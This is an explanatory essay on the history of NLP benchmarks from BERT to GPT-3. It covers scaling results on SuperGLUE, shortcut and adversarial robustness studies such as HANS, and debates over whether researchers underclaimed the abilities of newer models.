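In October 2019, five months after SuperGLUE appeared, Google's T5 scored 88.9 on it, less than a point below the human score. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* introduced T5, which handles every task by writing text. Given the sentences "I hate pigeons" and "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", for example, it has to write "entailment" because the second follows from the first. One T5 model could therefore do many tasks, and the team fine-tuned a single model on all of SuperGLUE at once in most of their experiments. For their final leaderboard entry, however, they used the less general method of fine-tuning on each task separately, because fine-tuning on all the tasks together slightly lowered accuracy on some of them.

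The team also trained T5 in five sizes, which gives an unusually clear picture of what scale did for a fine-tuned model.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE average | Gain over the previous size | Points below the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | – | 26.5 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

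Each model has between 3.5 and 4 times as many parameters as the one before. The gains could be read as diminishing returns, or as continued progress, since each increase in size removed more than 40 per cent of the remaining gap to human performance. The scores can't show which reading is right, because the test left little room for a much better model to stand out. Size also explained only part of the improvement. When the team gave a 220-million-parameter model about 30 times as much pretraining, its average on the practice questions rose from 71.4 to 73.9, and their other design changes raised it to 75.6.

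*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed BERT's attention so that it handled the content and position of each word separately. On 29 December 2020, a version with 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as T5, became the first single model to pass the human score, averaging 89.9 to people's 89.8. This was good evidence that a better design could make up for size, although the team also had to make DeBERTa larger to reach that score.

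The model's lead over people was fragile, as it was ahead on three of the eight tasks and behind on five. Its biggest advantage, about nine points, came on a reading test whose scoring the T5 team had already suspected of favouring machines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a 2023 paper on such claims, also judged the human scores unreliable, since some of them came from samples of only 100 test questions. Pengcheng He and colleagues described their result as a milestone towards general AI but said the model was by no means as intelligent as a person. They pointed out that people can use what they know to do a new task after few or no demonstrations.

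### Why did so many researchers work on BERT?

BERT was free, and using it took little computation. Devlin and colleagues released their code and the pretrained parameters, and anyone who downloaded them could reproduce any result in the paper within a few hours on a graphics processor. Pretraining took much more computation. Pengcheng He and colleagues used 96 graphics processors for about 20 days to pretrain a DeBERTa model of roughly BERT's size. But the developer had to pretrain a model only once, and university researchers could then study it or adapt it to whatever interested them. When Nangia and Bowman wanted to test how much labelled data mattered, they chose BERT because they could get its code and parameters.

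Shared software made BERT even easier to adopt. Gururaja and colleagues heard that new students needed a few weeks to get started instead of the six months it once took, and that some got record-level results within an hour of taking up a problem. Toolkits such as Hugging Face's let people load a standard model instead of writing their own. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," one participant said. Other approaches became harder by comparison, because a researcher with an unusual idea also had to build the tools.

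In 2021, 46.7 per cent of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever passed 20 per cent in a year: the original transformer paper, with 27 per cent in 2021, and an older paper on word vectors, with 21 per cent in 2019. Not every paper that cited BERT used it, so the figure shows how central the model was to discussion rather than how many people ran it. Anna Rogers, then a young postdoctoral researcher, told Quanta Magazine that her group had decided to work on BERT because it was trending. She remembered thinking that she was in no position to say the whole field was wrong.

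### What did a high score say about generality?

BERT's score on GLUE was an average over separately fine-tuned copies of the model, although the leaderboard entry looked like a single system. A higher average therefore showed that pretraining provided a better starting point for many tasks, but not that any one model could do them all or take on a task nobody had prepared it for. BERT's users had little reason to ask whether one model could do this, since adapting a copy to each task was so easy.

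Fine-tuning also relied on plentiful labelled data. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned the larger BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE average fell from 80.5 to 68.5, below the best system at GLUE's launch. On MNLI, which normally supplies 393,000 examples, accuracy dropped from 86.7 to 61.8 per cent. The crowdworkers had seen only 20 examples of each task. Nangia and Bowman concluded that the field should concentrate on learning from smaller training sets, and SuperGLUE followed their advice by including three tasks with fewer than 600 examples each.

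These researchers had noticed the problem that few-shot prompting would later address. They expected better learning methods to solve it, and their tests still supplied hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3, given only a handful of SuperGLUE examples in its prompt, scored well below the best fine-tuned models, so a reader who looked only at the ranking would have seen a huge model ranked below smaller ones.

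The tests also left out most writing tasks. Wang and colleagues wanted SuperGLUE tasks that a computer could mark reliably, and they rejected some text-generation tasks because automatic scores did not match human opinion well enough. The rule was sensible for a fair competition, but it meant that a model could become much better at writing essays or explaining answers without gaining a point.

Many researchers knew that benchmarks were too narrow. Nearly all the participants in the study by Gururaja and colleagues considered them increasingly inadequate, though many still thought them necessary. One said that "classification was solved" in 2020. But when asked what it meant to solve something, most participants said only that a model could solve a particular data set, and rarely or never the underlying problem. They also described strong incentives to keep competing on benchmarks, because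 reviewers accepted an improved score as a result in itself but wanted more justification for other kinds of work.

### Was scaling a breakthrough or just a way to win?

Samuel Bowman recalled that people expected little improvement on BERT without new breakthroughs, which fits what researchers wrote at the time. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang, Bowman and colleagues predicted that significant progress would require substantive innovations in several areas of machine learning, and that the gaps between BERT and people would be hard to close. T5 closed most of the gap within months, and its developers said they aimed to compare and combine existing techniques, not to propose new ones.

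Julian Michael, another author of the SuperGLUE paper, was then a doctoral student and later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers. Michael told Quanta Magazine that benchmarks had turned into "a scaling game", in which larger models could master any test researchers devised, and that this did not seem inherently interesting. He was complaining about the research, not predicting that scaling would fail. Someone who felt this way could expect larger models to keep winning and still give little thought to what they might eventually be able to do.

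The interviews by Gururaja and colleagues suggest that this attitude was part of a longer pattern. Participants described a cycle in which an important paper introduces a method and a wave of "exploit" work applies it to one task after another. When the easy results run out, researchers turn to "explore" work, looking for the method's flaws or for something new. Most participants gave exploit work low status, though one joked that they could find their own by sorting their papers by number of citations. Another said that fine-tuning BERT for a new task would probably give high accuracy, and "that's fine. That's the end."

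The participants disagreed about where scaling belonged in this cycle. Some saw it as exploit work, a reliable recipe that needed more hardware but few ideas, and one called it a bad way to achieve the field's goals. A minority thought recent scaling was different because it produced surprising new abilities, whereas earlier efforts had brought diminishing returns, and some stressed how much difficult engineering it took. Few valued scaling highly as a research contribution. The participants gave these opinions after ChatGPT's release, so the opinions don't show what they expected in 2019. But if scaling already had low status then, as Michael's account suggests, ambitious academics had a reason to leave it to companies.

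Bowman drew the opposite lesson from the same leaderboards. He often checked that entries were genuine before they appeared, so he saw nearly every result as it came in. He told Quanta Magazine that more and more of them were old or simple ideas on a larger scale, and that he came to see scale as the main influence on how far the technology would go. He expected "pretty powerful general systems" to follow. He was recalling this in 2025, after joining Anthropic, and his account may understate his early doubts.

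Published evidence supported him, some of it from the work on BERT. When Devlin and colleagues widened the model and increased it from 3 layers to 24, its accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9 to 86.6 per cent. Accuracy rose by almost as much on a paraphrase test with only 3,600 labelled examples, and they believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models help on tasks with so little data. The SuperGLUE paper emphasised innovation, but it also listed growing models, computing power and data among the causes of progress on GLUE. DeBERTa is the main exception, since it overtook a far larger model through better design.

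Bowman's conclusion still went beyond what the scores showed. Larger pretrained models were better starting points for fine-tuning, including across T5 models that varied nearly 200-fold in size. But a leaderboard of fine-tuned models could not show whether a larger model would also need less fine-tuning, or none.

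## What did tests of fine-tuned models show, and how far could the results be generalised?

A fine-tuned model can score highly on a benchmark without learning the intended task, by exploiting patterns in how people wrote the examples. Ordinary test questions rarely reveal this, because they usually come from the same source as the training examples. Between 2017 and 2020, several teams built tests that could reveal it, and the models often did badly. Other researchers cited these failures for years, sometimes as evidence about newer models that nobody had put through the same tests.

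### How quickly could BERT learn a new task?

In January 2019, a team at DeepMind examined how close models such as BERT were to what it called general linguistic intelligence (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, 2019). The team defined this as the ability to adapt quickly to new tasks by reusing knowledge of a language's words, grammar, meanings and conventions. A model with this ability would handle many kinds of task, learn new ones with little practice, and remember the old ones. The team tested the smaller version of BERT and a system built on ELMo.

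Both systems needed about 40,000 labelled examples to come close to their best scores on SQuAD (question answering) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). Yogatama and colleagues thought this surprisingly high for models that had already been trained on so much text. Pretraining still helped a great deal. BERT scored 86.5 on SQuAD, using a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, while a transformer of the same design without pretraining scored 14.9 after using the whole training set.

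A final score doesn't show how much training a model needed to reach it, so the team proposed a second measure, codelength. Suppose Alice has a list of questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and Alice wants to send him the answers in as few bits as possible. Both train identical copies of a model on the answers sent so far, and Alice uses the model's predictions to encode the next answer. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is the model's loss on that answer in bits.

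MNLI has three possible labels. A model with no information about the answer gives each a probability of one third, so encoding each correct label takes 1.58 bits. If training raises the probability of the correct label to 0.9, encoding it takes 0.15 bits.

A model that guessed among three labels for the first 100 of 1,000 examples, and then always gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, would have a codelength of about 295 bits. A model that needed 500 examples to do equally well would end with the same score, but its codelength would be about 869 bits, almost three times as long. In practice, Yogatama and colleagues retrained their models after blocks of 10,000 or 40,000 examples, because retraining after every example would have taken far too much computation.

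Codelength showed a benefit from earlier training that final scores barely reflected. When the team first trained BERT on other labelled tasks, including other kinds of question answering, its final SQuAD score rose only from 86.5 to 87.1, but its codelength on SQuAD fell from about 102,000 bits to 32,000. This version of BERT scored 62.9 before it had trained on any SQuAD examples, whereas ordinary BERT had to begin by guessing. BERT's need for tens of thousands of examples therefore depended on its earlier training.

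After fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD, the team also tested it on four other sets of questions, with no further training. For comparison, they trained another copy on a random mixture of all the tasks.

| Data set | Kind of question | BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD | BERT trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Questions about a Wikipedia passage | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions, with evidence found on the web | 35.6 | 72.5 |
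| QuAC | A student's questions in a conversation about an article | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL | Who did what to whom in a sentence | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE | Facts that a text gives about a person or thing | 55.3 | 88.2 |

Yogatama and colleagues concluded that learning a data set is very different from learning a task. The low scores did not surprise them, since the questions came from such different sources. BERT could do well on most of these data sets at once when trained on a mixture of them, so its weak transfer came largely from training on SQuAD alone.

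Training on one task after another also made the model forget earlier tasks. When the team went on to train the SQuAD model on TriviaQA or MNLI, its SQuAD score fell rapidly. This happened even with MNLI, which had its own output layer, so the new training must have altered parameters inside BERT that the model needed for SQuAD. The team tried many learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the parameters, and found none that gave good results on the new task while preserving the old one. Mixing the tasks avoided the forgetting, but a developer would then need every task at the start, or have to retrain on all of them whenever a new one arrived.

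The team thought the field still lacked several basic components, including better ways to learn tasks in sequence and a memory that adapts quickly. Their results counted against BERT-style fine-tuning as a route to generality, but they expected progress on models that generate text to drive progress towards general linguistic intelligence. A perfect language model, they wrote, could in theory do any language task posed as a question. They published this two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Few-shot prompting, which developed later, cannot cause this kind of forgetting because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

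### Could one misleading sentence fool a question-answering system?

Before ELMo or BERT existed, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen SQuAD systems by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer, John Elway. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," which resembles the question but doesn't answer it, one of the better systems changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

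A program drafted these sentences. It replaced important words in the question with opposites, or with similar names and numbers, chose a false answer of the same type as the true one, and combined the changed question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. Jia and Liang tried up to five versions on each system and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

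The average score of the sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the test counted only the worst of several attempts, which penalises anyone who makes an occasional slip. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems lost 29 on average. In a closer study of four systems, 97 per cent of the new wrong answers were words taken from the added sentence. These systems were evidently relying on words that the question and passage had in common.

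Jia and Liang also tried to fix the problem by retraining one system on passages with misleading sentences. Its score on such passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the misleading sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid some false answers it had seen in training.

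This is strong evidence about the question-answering systems of 2017. Their developers had trained them on SQuAD without first pretraining a language model, so the experiment could not show whether pretraining would help.

### What shortcuts did BERT learn?

Two teams found weaknesses in BERT. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) used a test in which each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions. The model must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

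BERT's best run of twenty reached 77 per cent, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao were suspicious, because the task seems to require knowledge about search engines and monopolies that nobody had supplied. They found that the word "not" was a clue to the answer. In 64 per cent of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was correct 61 per cent of the time. Other common words were similar clues. When they showed BERT the two assumptions without any claim or reason, it still reached 71 per cent.

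They then added a reversed copy of every item. In the Google example, the claim became that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, which made the other assumption the right one. With both versions included, each word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments, which is a fair description of the copies they had fine-tuned. But the original training set had only 1,210 examples, and BERT failed to learn much from it in five of the twenty runs, so the experiment doesn't show what BERT could have learned from more examples without the clues.

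McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for shortcuts that they expected models to learn from MNLI. In that data set, a sentence made entirely of words from another sentence usually follows from it. The training examples include 2,158 cases where this rule works and 261 where it fails. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which break the rule or a narrower version of it. They gave the test to the smaller BERT, which had scored 84 per cent on MNLI.

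| Shortcut | Example where it fails | Accuracy where it works (per cent) | Accuracy where it fails (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| Accept any unbroken run of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase from the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

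Guessing would give 50 per cent, so BERT did far worse than chance when the shortcuts failed. Crowdworkers averaged only 76 per cent, but they did equally well whether or not the shortcuts worked. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data for much of the problem. Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object, but nothing in MNLI showed that this distinction mattered for the task. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8 per cent of the original training set's size, BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent. Some of this gain probably came from memorising sentence patterns. When they left certain patterns out of the added examples, BERT handled some of the omitted patterns well but got others completely wrong.

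Results from one fine-tuned copy of BERT also did not reliably generalise to other copies. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies on the same MNLI data. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary questions, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent when they had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found similar instability in several tests of this kind, with BERT and with newer models. They traced the instability mainly to the similarity of the examples within each test. If many sentences follow one pattern, a small change in the model can reverse its answers to all of them.

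These results made researchers more suspicious of high scores. Benjamin Heinzerling, a postdoctoral researcher, discussed them in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary cues. He recommended assuming that a successful model had learned nothing useful until someone proved otherwise, but added that nobody was calling BERT or deep learning useless.

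### Linzen's criticism of the standard evaluation

Tal Linzen, who had helped to create HANS, thought the field's usual way of measuring progress encouraged these failures. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), he called this method "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" (PAID) evaluation. Under PAID, developers may pretrain on any amount of text, and the test questions come from the same source as the fine-tuning examples.

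Linzen objected that such comparisons ignored how much text each model had needed. He estimated that BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018 and that, within about a year, XLNet was trained on 13 billion, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) on 28 billion and T5 on 130 billion. A person hears or reads fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. T5 had beaten BERT by about 20 points on SuperGLUE, and Linzen attributed the improvement mainly to scale. A model that learned well from a few dozen million words could not have competed on that leaderboard, even if its design was much better.

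Linzen also objected to test questions that share the quirks of the training examples. Results on HANS had shown that a model could do very well on such questions by learning rules that no person would accept. He wanted experts to write the tests instead, and developers not to fine-tune on the benchmark itself. His proposed Generalization Leaderboard would train every model on the same moderate amount of text, test it in several languages, and favour models that needed little instruction for a new task.

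Some researchers replied to comparisons like Linzen's by pointing out that children also learn from seeing and handling things. Linzen agreed, but doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He proposed testing this by training models on images as well as text and measuring how much the images helped.

Other researchers took Linzen's concerns seriously enough to give his paper an honourable mention at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). But his goal was a machine that learns language as people do, and he said that progress under PAID was "at best orthogonal" to it, meaning that higher scores might bring the field no closer. Someone who only cared what a machine could eventually do, however much text it required, could accept his argument and still expect scaling to work.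 GPT-3, which appeared in the same month as the paper, could be given a new task with a handful of examples, as Linzen had hoped, but OpenAI's researchers had trained it on 300 billion tokens, far more text than a person encounters.

### Were researchers citing outdated failures?

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, worried about statements that make the best current systems seem much less capable than they are. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, called this "underclaiming". He first posted the paper in October 2021 as *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* and revised it before publication in 2022.

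His main example was Jia and Liang's experiment, which researchers kept citing as evidence about neural networks in general, although newer models made far fewer mistakes on the same data. Bowman compared the scores of BERT and XLNet, taken from Zhou and colleagues, with those of ReasoNet, the 2017 system with the highest ordinary score. The last row shows the scores of the people whom Jia and Liang tested on a sample of the questions.

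| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | Worst of several misleading sentences | One random misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT, smaller version | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet, smaller version | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 2017 | 93 | 80 | 89 |

Measured as the distance from a perfect score, error fell from 61 to 31 points with the worst misleading sentence and from 50 to 23 with a random one. Bowman concluded that two years of progress had halved the error. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because another 2017 system, Mnemonic Reader, had scored higher on the misleading passages, at 47 and 56, but the improvement is large either way. A random misleading sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with about 3 for people.

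Bowman quoted Linzen as one of those who had generalised too far. Linzen had written that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on examples unlike their training data, and had cited Jia and Liang as evidence. The criticism is only partly fair, because in the same sentence Linzen also cited HANS, which did test BERT. But by May 2020 BERT was a year and a half old and well behind the best models on SuperGLUE.

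To see how common such delays were, Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a large NLP conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. He later checked EMNLP, a conference held in late 2021, and found a median of two years. Ten papers are a small sample, but the pattern fits with BERT being popular and easy to work with.

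Bowman accepted that careful analysis takes time, and that researchers often choose an old model to reproduce earlier results. But he thought many of them could easily have tested newer models too, because RoBERTa and DeBERTa work so much like BERT that the same analysis can usually be run on them unchanged. If researchers tested only older models, anyone reviewing the literature would see the successes of the newest models alongside the failures of much older ones, and might conclude that the successes were not real.

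Results on the Winograd test in SuperGLUE show how quickly such a conclusion could go out of date. A model has to work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". BERT did slightly worse than chance. In 2019, Nangia and Bowman called a similar test in GLUE a serious blind spot for modern neural networks, since no system on the leaderboard could beat a program that always gave the most common answer. By the end of 2020, DeBERTa scored 96 per cent on the SuperGLUE version. Wang and colleagues had suggested that BERT did badly because the training set was small and nobody had added to it, so better training data may account for some of the improvement.

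Bowman also warned about tests whose writers keep only the questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. If people disagree about some answers, a test writer could produce a set on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman thought absolute scores on these tests were meaningless as measures of ability, but he found papers that quoted them without explaining how the questions had been chosen. He similarly criticised papers that overstated Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument about text and meaning.

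He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model had failed, whether better ones existed, and whether the test's designers had set out to trick that model or a similar one. He asked for less detail in reports of successes, because developers usually repeat a successful result with each new model, while few people recheck old failures.

Bowman argued that underclaiming could do practical harm. A company that can see its system working will not believe researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming could also leave people unprepared for much more capable systems. He expected progress to continue even if researchers ran out of ideas, because cheaper computing would allow training on a larger scale, though he spoke of major upheavals over "many years or decades". He wrote this in 2021, so it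 is better evidence of his views at the time than his 2025 interview.

### Was resistance to hype the cause?

Bowman presented underclaiming as a well-meant but excessive reaction to hype. nostalgebraist agreed with his criticisms of particular papers but doubted this explanation, because academics also understate existing work in many fields with little hype. In nostalgebraist's view, authors want the best current method to look bad so that their own looks better, and they want to show that their work solves an important unsolved problem. They also often cite a paper because everyone else does, without checking what it found.

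Bowman's examples fit this account well. Some papers cited Jia and Liang to introduce a method that would fix the problem. nostalgebraist pointed out that saying language systems can't do something and then presenting one that can would be a strange way to restrain hype. Another example, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a broad review that describes the 2017 systems as state of the art. nostalgebraist thought it had probably just repeated an old description.

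Bowman largely agreed. An earlier draft had given a similar explanation, he said, but he had changed it partly because people would be more willing to keep reading if he described their motives charitably. He admitted that the new version was a little too charitable. But he added that perhaps most NLP research now consisted of analysis and new data sets, where authors have no method of their own to promote and so have different incentives. His paper therefore documents underclaiming well, but it is weak evidence that NLP researchers were deliberately resisting enthusiasm about large models, since many may simply have been writing introductions in the usual way.

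### What did the failures imply about scaling?

A proper test of scaling would compare models of one design in several sizes, which none of these experiments did. Jia and Liang studied systems without a pretrained language model, and McCoy and colleagues tested only one size of BERT on HANS. Niven and Kao compared two sizes of BERT. On the flawed version of their test, the smaller model's best run reached 68.5 per cent and the larger model's reached 77. They could explain the larger model's whole score by clues in the wording, so its extra size had apparently made it better at using those clues. They warned that controlling for such clues would matter more as models became stronger.

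The tests gave good reason to distrust rising benchmark scores, including the leaderboard results that had persuaded Bowman that scale was important. But they were not evidence that larger models would fail to learn anything deeper.

Several researchers nevertheless suspected that better design was the remedy. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that models might need stronger inductive biases (built-in preferences for some generalisations over others), and Zhou and colleagues recommended designing models with more of them. Even after DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, He and colleagues proposed giving it a more explicit way to combine the parts of a sentence, perhaps by joining neural networks to symbolic methods. Anyone who accepted Sutton's argument would have expected larger general models to make such additions unnecessary.

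The experiments could not settle which view was right. The HANS tests included SPINN, a model that received the grammatical structure of every sentence in advance. Where the shortcuts failed, SPINN scored between 2 and 11 per cent, no better overall than BERT. Adding suitable training examples helped both models far more than SPINN's built-in grammar had. But SPINN was only one older design, and McCoy and colleagues had not tested a much larger model or one pretrained on much more text.

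The results were even harder to apply to few-shot prompting. BERT learned its shortcuts from thousands of labelled examples in which they usually worked, whereas a model prompted with ten examples has much less chance to learn patterns peculiar to a data set. Prompted models could have other weaknesses, which researchers would have to find by testing those models directly. Zhao and colleagues found one when they reordered the examples given to GPT-3.

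## Why did the GPT-3 paper persuade some readers and disappoint others?

OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave researchers their first large sets of scores for prompted models. In the spring of 2020, most readers had only those scores and some printed samples to judge by. Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks without training it for them, and on most of them it scored below the best fine-tuned systems. The paper persuaded readers who cared most that GPT-3 could attempt these tasks without specific training, and disappointed those who cared most about its lower scores.

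### GPT-2 without task training

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it called the model's reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering "rudimentary". The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), reports how models of several sizes performed on these four tasks without further training. The researchers wanted another way to build systems that handle many tasks, because they thought it would be very difficult to keep producing labelled data on the scale that ordinary training seemed to need.

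GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, which tests question answering in a conversation about a passage. By May 2020, the best fine-tuned system scored more than 35 points higher. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4 per cent of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It could translate a little between French and English, although OpenAI had filtered out non-English text and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the training data.

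The researchers had GPT-2 summarize an article by adding "tl;dr" after it and treating whatever the model wrote next as the summary. nostalgebraist thought nobody would want to work this way in practice, but admired the results as people admire a child prodigy, because GPT-2 did much better than its lack of preparation would suggest.

### The case against fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues conceded that GPT-2 performed far worse than fine-tuned models, but they still wanted to avoid fine-tuning. It requires thousands of labelled examples, which would be hard to collect for a task such as criticising a short story.

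"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also warned that large models trained on narrow sets of examples were at greater risk of learning shortcuts. It cited HANS as well as Niven and Kao's study of arguments, so critics of benchmark scores had supplied part of the case for a much larger model.

The team trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. For most few-shot tests, they drew examples at random from the task's training set, up to the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once.

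One prompt in the GPT-3 paper asks for corrections to English grammar. It begins with "Poor English input: I eated the purple berries." and then "Good English output: I ate the purple berries." More sentences follow in the same format, and GPT-3 has to supply the corrected versions. Only the labels and examples show what counts as good English. Given "Mary arranged for, in St. Louis, John to rent a house cheap", GPT-3 put the words in a natural order but dropped "cheap", which changed the meaning.

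Examples could make a large difference by showing what kind of answer was wanted. In the LAMBADA test, the missing word is always the last word of a sentence, but the standard format doesn't indicate this, so a language model may predict a longer continuation. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as sentences with a blank to fill. GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent with no examples, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with several. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so only the larger models benefited from it.

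### What did GPT-3 score on SuperGLUE?

Each prompt contained 32 examples on SuperGLUE, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues had designed to be hard for BERT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the official test questions. For three of the tasks, the average also includes a second measure.

| Task | What the model must do | GPT-3, prompted | Larger BERT, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
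|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a text supports a statement | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA | Choose the cause or effect of an event | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| RTE | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
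| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | Judge every proposed answer to a question about a passage | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a statement about a passage | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| Average | | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

BERT had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples across these tasks. Brown and colleagues calculated that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake it, but this number is only approximate because they compared GPT-3's score on practice questions with BERT's score on the test. For most tasks, they also drew a new set of examples for every question, so GPT-3 used many more than 32 labelled examples over the whole test, though never more than 32 at once.

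GPT-3 failed most clearly on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. One question uses "outfitter" in a sentence about supplies for a safari and in another about buying boots. GPT-3 did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing with any of the several phrasings the team tried. They noticed that GPT-3 was often weak at comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that this might be because it read only from left to right.

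### Where else did GPT-3 do well or badly?

The gap between GPT-3 and earlier systems varied enormously between tests.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answering quiz questions | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
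| HellaSwag | Choosing how a story or set of instructions ends | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| ARC, harder version | School science questions | 51.4 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| QuAC | A student's questions to a teacher | 41.5 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| DROP | Reading that requires counting and sums | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE, high school | English examination questions | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The TriviaQA result stood out because the system that had scored 68.0 could look up documents, while GPT-3 could use only what was stored in its parameters. T5, which also answered without looking up documents, had reached only 50.1 after fine-tuning on the questions, or 60.5 with pretraining adapted to such questions. But on QuAC, GPT-3 scored 13 points below a system built on ELMo, a 2018 model.

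The difference between model sizes was most striking in arithmetic. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80 per cent of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the team searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also looked like those a person makes when working out a sum.

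The searches mattered because a bug had left some test material in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much. When Brown and colleagues removed every question that might have leaked, most scores barely changed. They put a warning beside two results, including one on everyday physical knowledge where GPT-3 had beaten the previous best score. In informal tests, they had also found that GPT-3 struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

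*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported a test in which about 80 Americans per model judged whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. They were right 52 per cent of the time about GPT-3's articles and 76 per cent of the time about the smallest model's. The test measured how well a model writes, which SuperGLUE did not.

### How could the same scores look like failure or success?

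GPT-3 disappointed readers who judged it as an ordinary entry on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. It had sixteen times as many parameters as T5 but scored 17 points lower. It beat the larger version of BERT by less than 3 points, though that model dated from 2018 and had about one five-hundredth as many parameters.

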